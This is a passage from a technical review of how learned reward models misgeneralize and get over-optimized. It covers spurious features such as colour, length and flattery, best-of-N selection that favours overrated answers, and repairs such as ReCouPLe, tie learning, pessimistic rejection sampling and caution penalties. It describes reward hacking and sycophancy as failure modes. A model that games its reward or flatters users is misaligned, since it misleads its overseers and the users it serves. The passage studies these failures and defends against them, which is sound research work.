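To find out how much the timing could improve, the researchers trained two further systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, which would be cheating in a real application. Both far outperformed all the other methods. The one that received the raw image asked at 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was visible and never otherwise. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked at 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin visible and 13.4 per cent without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

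The likely reason is that the agent's internal representation barely registers the coin, if at all. In training, the agent could learn nothing from the coin that it couldn't learn from its own position in the level, so tracking the coin was unnecessary. Uncertainty measures and anomaly detectors that read such a network can't react to a feature the network has discarded.

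## Reward models learned from human comparisons

CoinRun's designers could program its reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate robot. Engineers instead show people two options at a time, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Like the agents that valued a wall, a reward model can learn to value a feature that accompanies the better option in every comparison, even if that feature isn't what made the option better.

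### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each option a score $r$ and makes the probability that people prefer A to B depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means 73 per cent and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. Brown and Young used the same formula to describe what their maze agents preferred. For a language model, training goes as follows:

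1. A person reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one.
2. The reward model scores each answer separately.
3. The formula converts the difference in scores into $p$, the probability of the choice that the person made.
4. The loss for the pair is $-\ln p$, which is small if the model gave that choice a high probability.
5. Gradient descent raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with a force proportional to $1 - p$.

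If the two answers have equal scores, $p$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the force is 0.5. When the preferred answer scores 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.13 and the force to 0.12. When it scores 2 lower, the force is 0.88, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that human comparisons constrain only the differences between a reward model's scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the model's predictions of which answers people prefer. Differences are enough for a filter that ranks candidates, but a filter with a threshold needs each score to have a fixed meaning. If people compared two dangerous answers, the data show which one they judged less bad, but not that both should be rejected. The survey advises treating such scores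 as rankings unless someone has checked their calibration. Setting a threshold therefore requires some candidates that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable outright.

A comparison also records which answer won but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds the strength of each preference, estimated from how far several annotators agreed. This improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench, a test set unlike the training data, and matched ordinary training there with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Annotators' response times didn't work as a measure of strength. Even random strengths raised accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, but they didn't help on RewardBench, so a gain on familiar data may not show that the strength estimates are informative.

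### A red box and a stated reason

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and people always prefer the large one. As with the coin and the wall, a model can't learn from these examples whether size or colour matters. A model that relies more on colour than on size will give a higher score to the small box when the small box is red and the large one is blue.

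Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with four tasks: picking up, pushing, placing or pulling the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The test swapped the colours. The table shows results for two of the tasks, as the percentage of pairs that image-based reward models ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

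| Training | Pick, usual colours | Pick, swapped | Pull, usual colours | Pull, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 83.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Comparisons, four tasks together | 86.7 | 53.3 | 100 | 58.7 |
| Four tasks, with reasons as an extra training target | 86.7 | 80.7 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Four tasks, with ReCouPLe | 98.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 98.0 |

The model trained only on pulling was always right with the usual colours and wrong 19 times out of 20 after the swap. Training on all four tasks helped because red was right in only some of them. But that model also received a description of the task, so it could still learn to prefer red for pulling and blue for pushing.

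ReCouPLe, the researchers' own method, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable encoder turns each attempt at the task into a vector $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

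Each part contributes to the score. Training requires the part along the reason to predict the preference by itself. The table shows the stricter of two versions, in which the remainder must contribute the same amount to both attempts, so it can't explain the choice. Sharing reasons between tasks also matters, because "The cube is larger" goes with red in two tasks and blue in two, which makes size the simplest feature that fits the phrase in all four.

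ReCouPLe's advantage over plain comparisons was smaller when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. With two tasks, ReCouPLe ranked 82.0 per cent of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly, against 60.0 per cent for the plain model. With four tasks, ReCouPLe ranked 77.3 per cent correctly and the plain model 70.7 per cent, and the plain model did better on pulling.

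Hwang and colleagues also trained models on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking and placing it over a wall, then tested them on a new task, picking and placing without a wall. The model trained on plain comparisons judged 54.7 per cent of pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. The two versions of ReCouPLe, which also use stated reasons, judged 66.3 and 62.7 per cent correctly. The reasons helped, but a model that is wrong on a third of pairs would make a poor filter.

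People don't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 78.3 per cent, against 54.0 per cent for a model trained on that task without reasons. Collecting more comparisons was a poor substitute for reasons. As the number rose from 200 to 2,000 per task, the methods without ReCouPLe's split soon stopped improving, while ReCouPLe reached 91.3 per cent.

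In these experiments, a program generated all the preferences and reasons from the true goal. People may give reasons that are incomplete or mistaken, and nobody has yet tested how well ReCouPLe works with such reasons.

### Length and flattery

Preference data for language models contain similar coincidences, though rarely perfect ones. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful, and models trained on human feedback still show sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts.

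These biases vary with the data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models for mathematics gave longer answers lower scores. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So these data don't consistently reward flattery. A reward model could still learn to favor agreement from cases where the user was right, and then favor it where the user is wrong.

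One repair trains the reward model on ties, which developers might otherwise discard as uninformative. If people judge two answers equally good, the target probability is 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If one of those answers is twice as long, the model can match the target only if length doesn't affect the score or another feature cancels its effect. Such ties therefore push the weight on length towards zero. *Selective Tie Learning* chooses the ties that do most to reduce reliance on features like this. The repair requires that annotators be allowed to answer "equally good" and that the data include pairs that differ in the suspect feature but not in quality.

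Removing a reward model's bias toward long answers can also do damage, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections, one that balanced the data by length and one that gave length a separate score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that a model that can no longer earn reward through length may turn to a related feature, most likely sycophancy or a confident tone. Developers who correct one feature should therefore measure the others before and after the correction.

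### Matching new objects to familiar ones

More varied comparisons can't cover every object a household robot will encounter. Amin and colleagues distinguish two ways a learned reward fails in a new setting. In reward misspecification, the reward captures a narrower rule than the person intended, as with the robot that learned to avoid laptops. In out-of-distribution misgeneralization, the reward is right for the training objects but gives arbitrary values to new ones, as with the molding clay.

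Their method, GIFT, leaves the learned reward alone and changes what it receives. It learns the reward from demonstrations, not from pairwise comparisons, though it also uses a contrast between better and worse behaviour. A language model, GPT-4o, sees what the person did next to what a simple planner would have done in the same scene. It then states the intent that explains the difference, for example keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When the robot meets new objects, the language model decides whether each one is relevant to that intent. GIFT replaces a relevant object with its training counterpart and treats the others as distractors. If $f$ is this replacement and $\xi'$ the new course of action, the score is

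$$\tilde R(\xi') = R\big(f(\xi')\big)$$

The reward function still accounts only for laptops, but GIFT now represents a camera as a laptop in the function's input. In the art-class example, GIFT treats molding clay as a paintbrush and a toothbrush as a distractor.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the score identified the behaviour the person would prefer. GIFT did about 20 per cent better than the next best method at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and about 7 per cent better at moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by similar descriptions, or by asking the language model without giving it the intent. Matching by appearance or description confused broomsticks and toothbrushes with paintbrushes. Without the intent, the language model often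 missed relevant objects.

GIFT needs a correct statement of intent, which neither demonstrations nor comparisons contain. Amin and colleagues prove that if the reward changes smoothly, the replacement distorts the score by at most an amount proportional to the dissimilarity between the old and new situations. But the proof measures dissimilarity by the inferred intent, so it gives no protection when the language model infers the wrong intent. GIFT also has no way to abstain under uncertainty. In the experiments, the language model received clean descriptions of the objects, which a robot would normally have to produce from its cameras.

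### Explicit and implicit reward models

The design of a reward model also affects how it generalizes, even when the comparisons are the same. An explicit reward model adds an output layer $u$ to a language model and computes the score from $h$, the network's internal representation of the whole prompt and answer. An implicit one has no such layer. Its score comes from the formula for the best policy under a distance penalty, which we can solve for the reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and so cancels in comparisons, this gives

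$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit score measures how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. Direct preference optimization, a popular training method, fits this score to comparisons, so the language model it produces is also a reward model.

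In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and Bradley-Terry loss. They then changed either the subject or the wording of the answers, mainly by paraphrasing or translating them. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly. Guessing would get 50 per cent right.

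| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | New subject (mathematics and code) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subject (chat and code) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, and after training on mathematics they performed close to chance. They did better than explicit models when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. When it changed from mathematics and code to chat, neither kind was useful.

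Razin and colleagues attribute implicit models' weakness with new wording to how training on one answer changes the scores of others. Two answers with the same meaning usually have similar internal representations, so when training raises an explicit model's score for one, it also raises the score for the other. An implicit model raises a score by making particular words more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, making "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable and so lower its score, even though the two mean the same. In a simplified case with one-word answers and a fixed internal representation, they prove that an implicit model never exceeds 50 per cent accuracy on words it didn't see in training.

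In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement. On paraphrases of those statements, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly and preferred disagreement in almost all the others.

An implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, which counts against other researchers' suggestion that implicit models struggle because they must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, without producing a single correct route. The word-level explanation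 fits the evidence better, but the implicit models' advantage on new subjects remains unexplained.

### Answers from newer models and other datasets

A reward model often has to judge answers from a language model that didn't exist when people made the comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that open preference datasets typically contain answers from outdated or mismatched models. It calls generalization to new prompts, answers and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling. In results that Liu and colleagues collect, replacing some words in answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 per cent, while translating the prompts lowered it only to 70.3 per cent.

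One repair is to reweight the old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, weighting each answer by how likely the current policy is to write it relative to the original policy. An answer that has gone from 1 per cent to 10 per cent of the policy's output counts ten times as much. This clearly improved results on summarization and chat. The method requires the probability that the original policy gave to every answer in the data. Developers have these probabilities if they collected the comparisons themselves, but rarely have them for a public dataset. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answers that the original policy never wrote.

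Some evaluators transfer without retraining. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed close to the truth through 100 training steps, although it had been calibrated on answers from four other language models, not the policy it judged. The paper's comparison judge, calibrated on the same answers, undervalued the policy's correct answers about twice as much as the first judge did. This kind of calibration requires answers marked right or wrong, which comparisons alone don't provide.

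Switching to a different dataset changes the prompts, the style of the answers and the people judging them, all at the same time. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using large reward models that learned from the labels of smaller ones, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained on one of three helpfulness datasets and tested on the other two, then did the same with three harmlessness datasets. One large model beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on familiar data but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset.

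Their repair penalises the model when its internal representation of an answer moves away from that of a frozen copy of the original language model. The penalty is meant to preserve features that the training data happen not to require. The CoinRun agent probably lost track of the coin because it lost such a feature. For models trained on one helpfulness dataset, the gain over the teacher on another rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one model still ended 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. Unlike most of the other repairs, this one needs no further human judgements, but it depends on the original language model already representing whatever people care about.

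### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Comparisons are least informative for tasks with many steps, because when a person prefers one twenty-step attempt to another, the label doesn't show which step made the difference. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing evaluators judge such attempts in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. They assembled 1,171 pairs of attempts, one better and one worse, in which a language model used tools to carry out a request. A panel of language models assigned the labels, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed well with one another.

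The best evaluator, a general language model that read both attempts together, was right about 70 per cent of the time on average. The best reward model that scored each attempt separately was right 69 per cent of the time. On requests that the agent should have refused, the scoring models were right between 49 and 59 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 was right 85 per cent of the time. There were only 51 such pairs, so the scoring models' results are indistinguishable from guessing, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be chance. Accuracy fell sharply as inputs got longer, and several evaluators did worse than guessing on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 and the other general models in the test are no longer current, so newer judges may do better.

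Some of the errors seem to carry over from chat. Evaluators often scored an agent that made needless tool calls higher than one that simply answered. They also rewarded repeating a failed call unchanged. When the user changed the request halfway through, weaker evaluators rewarded agents that completed the original plan. They also tended to miss a harmful last step after a run of helpful ones, which is a serious fault in a filter meant to stop that step.

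Labels for individual steps would show where an attempt went wrong, but they take a lot of work to collect. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a collection of 278 computer tasks in which people marked the outcome of every attempt and whether each step was correct. Only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps were errors, so annotators checked about ten steps for each error they found.

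## What happens when candidates are selected for high scores

A reward model that ranks most pairs of answers correctly can still choose badly from a thousand answers. In best-of-N selection, the user sees only the highest-scoring of N answers, which favors answers that the reward model overrates. This can happen even when the prompts, the language model and the reward model are the same as in training, and the answers are sampled at random with no agent searching for the reward model's errors.

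### How selection changes the answers

An answer drawn at random has a one in a thousand chance of being among the 0.1 per cent that a reward model scores highest. Among 1,000 draws, at least one such answer turns up 63 per cent of the time, and the filter then always picks one. Selection therefore makes these answers more than 600 times as common.

Researchers usually measure such a shift by the KL divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the answers that the new policy gives. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

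$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence is 1.4 at N = 10 and only 5.9 at N = 1,000. Because it grows roughly with the logarithm of N, it can look small even when a very rare kind of answer has become the usual output.

Whether the shift does harm depends on the reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the mildest case, in which the score is the true value plus independent random noise. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, a candidate with score $s$ has the expected true value

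$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_e^2$ that of the errors. If the two are equal, the true value is on average half the score. With both variances at 1, the best of 10 scores averages 2.2 and the best of 1,000 averages 4.6, so the true values average 1.1 and 2.3. The score exaggerates more and more, but a larger N still gives a better answer.

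A rare defect can reverse this. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is defective, always gets the highest score and has a true value of −5, while the others are as before. The expected true value of the selected candidate is then the normal result times the chance that no candidate is defective, minus 5 times the chance that at least one is.

| N | Average true value without the defect | Chance of a defective candidate | Average true value with the defect |
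|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.03 |
| 40 | 1.53 | 3.9% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −2.32 |

The benefit peaks at around N = 40. By about N = 350 the filter does no better than a random choice, and at N = 1,000 it does great harm. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because the reward model ranks 75 per cent of random pairs correctly without the defect and 74.85 per cent with it.

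*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, and treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Even when scores are normally distributed, a wrong answer can score highest if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers.

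Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Then 50 per cent of right answers score above 1, compared with 31 per cent of wrong ones. The shares above 2 are equal. Only 0.13 per cent of right answers score above 4, compared with 2.3 per cent of wrong ones, so if both kinds are equally common, wrong answers outnumber right ones there by 17 to 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of N samples therefore helps when N is small but hurts when it is large. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the noise here depends on whether the answer is right. The paper also derives a warning sign, computed from the scores alone, that too many samples are being taken.

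### The overoptimization laws and their revisions

Gao and colleagues also measured how real reward models behave under selection. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and checked the results with the large model.

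The large model's score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original policy, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the answers improve at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement is lost. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so it took more selection to lose the gain. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its results peaked at almost the same distance.

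Independent normal noise can't explain a falling curve, so the researchers attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but beyond some length answers stop improving while the score keeps rising.

The formulas describe the reward models in these experiments and needn't hold for other kinds of error. In the example with the defective candidate, the gain peaks at a distance of about 1.65 and disappears by 2.2, well before twice the peak distance.

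*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 rated the models' answers above human-written ones. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

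The original experiments also raised doubts about the KL penalty, the usual protection during training. In them, the penalty worked much like stopping early: it limited how far the policy moved, but didn't improve the result at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a more general reason for doubt. It considers heavy-tailed errors, for which very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution:

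$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Suppose the chance that an answer's score has an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, raises its average score by about 200. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.13, less than that of choosing the higher-scoring of two answers. If the error is independent of quality, the answers are no better than before. With an exponential tail, $P(\text{error} > x) = e^{-x}$, moving 1 per cent of answers above 10,000 would require a divergence of about 100. A KL penalty therefore protects against large errors only if they are rare enough under the original policy.

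The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and a policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original. If a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

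$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a policy can't become much better while staying close to the original. The second applies because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can at best choose the best relevant one among them. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original can't increase the maximum gain, but it exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors.

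To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained small reward models on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then selected from as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ very closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), though $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). For the larger ones, the square root fitted clearly better. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 per cent. The study used no human preferences and trained no policies, so it is better evidence for the general shape of the curve than for any particular number.

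Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes should help more than collecting them all at the start. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final result, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

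### Why best-of-N fails at large N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how much best-of-N can lose when the reward model is accurate on average. They measure the reward model's error on answers from the original language model:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score and $r^*$ the true reward, both between 0 and 1. The result also depends on coverage, which describes how often the language model already gives the kind of answer we want. For a good policy $\pi^*$ that we would like to match, the coverage coefficient is

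$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If the language model answers correctly 5 per cent of the time, and $\pi^*$ gives those same correct answers all the time, every correct answer is 20 times as likely under $\pi^*$, so $C = 20$. A lower coefficient means better coverage. Once N is large enough relative to $C$, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

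$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include a bad answer with an inflated score. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in N by an amount $e$ and is right about all the others. Its average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is then $e^2/N$, so $e = \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. If overrated answers score higher than all others, best-of-N will pick one about 63 per cent of the time, even though the average error can be small. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, cases this bad exist for every sufficiently large N.

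Choosing N well limits the shortfall but doesn't remove it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with $C = 20$ and a typical error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best N is about 160 and the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most about 0.13. No method can guarantee a shortfall below about 0.04 in this setting. Best-of-N can come close to that only under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for every answer and not just on average. Even then, it needs the right N, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

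### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues also designed a method that reaches the better guarantee. It limits how much more common any answer can become, however many candidates the language model writes. The method aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ is a cut-off. It works as follows:

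1. The language model writes N answers and the reward model scores them.
2. The program sets $\lambda$ so that the second factor, the answer's weight, averages 1 over the N answers.
3. It goes through a set of N answers in turn and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(1 - \lambda)/\beta$.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random answer.

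Suppose a language model gives four equally common answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method returns the top answer three quarters of the time and the one scoring 0.6 a quarter of the time. A defective answer that occurs once in 1,000 draws and also scores 1 would get a weight of 3 too, so it would make up about 0.3 per cent of the output. Best-of-1,000 would return it far more often if the reward model ranked it first. The ordinary KL penalty gives less protection because its weights grow exponentially with the score.

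This is a form of pessimism because it treats high scores as less trustworthy on rare answers than on common ones. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Engineers can therefore make N as large as their compute allows and tune only $\beta$, though the best value depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, which they may not know.

In experiments, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-N depended on the reward model. The researchers compared the two at N = 8,192, using a language model called Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with a weak reward model called OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to unfiltered answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model they tested, best-of-N did slightly better, gaining 13.1 per cent against 12.4. Many of the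 other differences were within the margin of error.

The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat, because the researchers reported it at its best $\beta$ but didn't choose the best N for best-of-N. They suspect the gains were small because these tasks have right and wrong answers. All correct answers are equally good, as in the example with $C = 20$, so average and uniform coverage are the same and best-of-N is already close to the best possible method. Harm at large N is a real risk, but it may not appear even with thousands of candidates when the reward model is good and the task is familiar.

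### Making the selection less strict

A simpler repair is to let the top-scoring answer lose sometimes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study soft best-of-N, which chooses candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strict the selection is. When $\lambda$ is zero the choice is random, and as it grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The researchers first convert the scores to percentiles between 0 and 1, so an extreme score can't dominate just because it is large. With $\lambda = 10$ and many candidates, the top 0.1 per cent of answers make up about 1 per cent of the output.

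They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of candidates at random from prompt to prompt. Its results are close to those of the best policy under a KL penalty, and it has only one setting to choose.

To choose these settings, Khalaf and colleagues look for the point where stricter selection stops improving the true reward. For soft best-of-N, this is where the true reward and the score percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers:

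$$\text{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, u) = 0$$

If the covariance is positive, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so $\lambda$ can rise. A negative covariance means selection is already too strict. The program HedgeTune searches for the value of $\lambda$ at which the covariance is zero.

The search relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one peak or one low point as selection gets stricter. The paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the score and for those in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then yields an average true reward of 0.10 at N = 1, 0.17 at N = 4, 0.03 at N = 25 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so the average rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if the true reward rises with the score up to some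 point and falls after it. If the true reward varies with the score in a more complicated way, a search that stops at the first peak may miss a better setting.

In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5 per cent. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best $\lambda$ achieved roughly 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one. In some runs, a quarter of those labels were wrong. When selection began to reduce the true reward, a well-chosen $\lambda$ or N kept that reward at its peak. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the model.

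HedgeTune needs the true reward, or a much better judge, for a sample of answers. This is reasonable if such a judge is available but too slow or expensive to use every time. However, the resulting setting is right only for the relation between score and quality in that sample, so the safe amount of selection may change if the prompts or the language model change.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

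The methods so far set how much to trust high scores in general. Another approach lowers each answer's score according to an estimate of how unfamiliar the answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adapt an idea from exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. They turn the bonus into a penalty and call the method caution.

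The method uses a second network, the predictor, alongside the reward model. The reward model is frozen, and its internal representation of an answer after the first ten layers, $T(x,y)$, is the target. The predictor learns to produce the same representation, $P_\theta(x,y)$, from the same prompt and answer. It trains only on ordinary answers from the language model, so it should predict typical answers well and unusual ones badly. Its squared error is the penalty:

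$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The training needs no labels. The researchers used up to 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training set, with answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The main reward model was OASST DeBERTa, which is different from the OASST model used in the rejection sampling experiments. They put the scores and penalties on a common scale and selected from pools of 1 to 512 answers per problem.

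The experiments compared three ways of selecting candidates: by the reward model alone, by typicality alone (choosing the candidate with the smallest penalty), and by both together. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, and the methods were tested on new GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best N and at N = 512.

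| Test | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best N | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, best N | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, best N | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the two scores worked best. The penalty prevented most of the decline, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. Results were good for $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the reward model, and $\lambda = 1$ uses only typicality.

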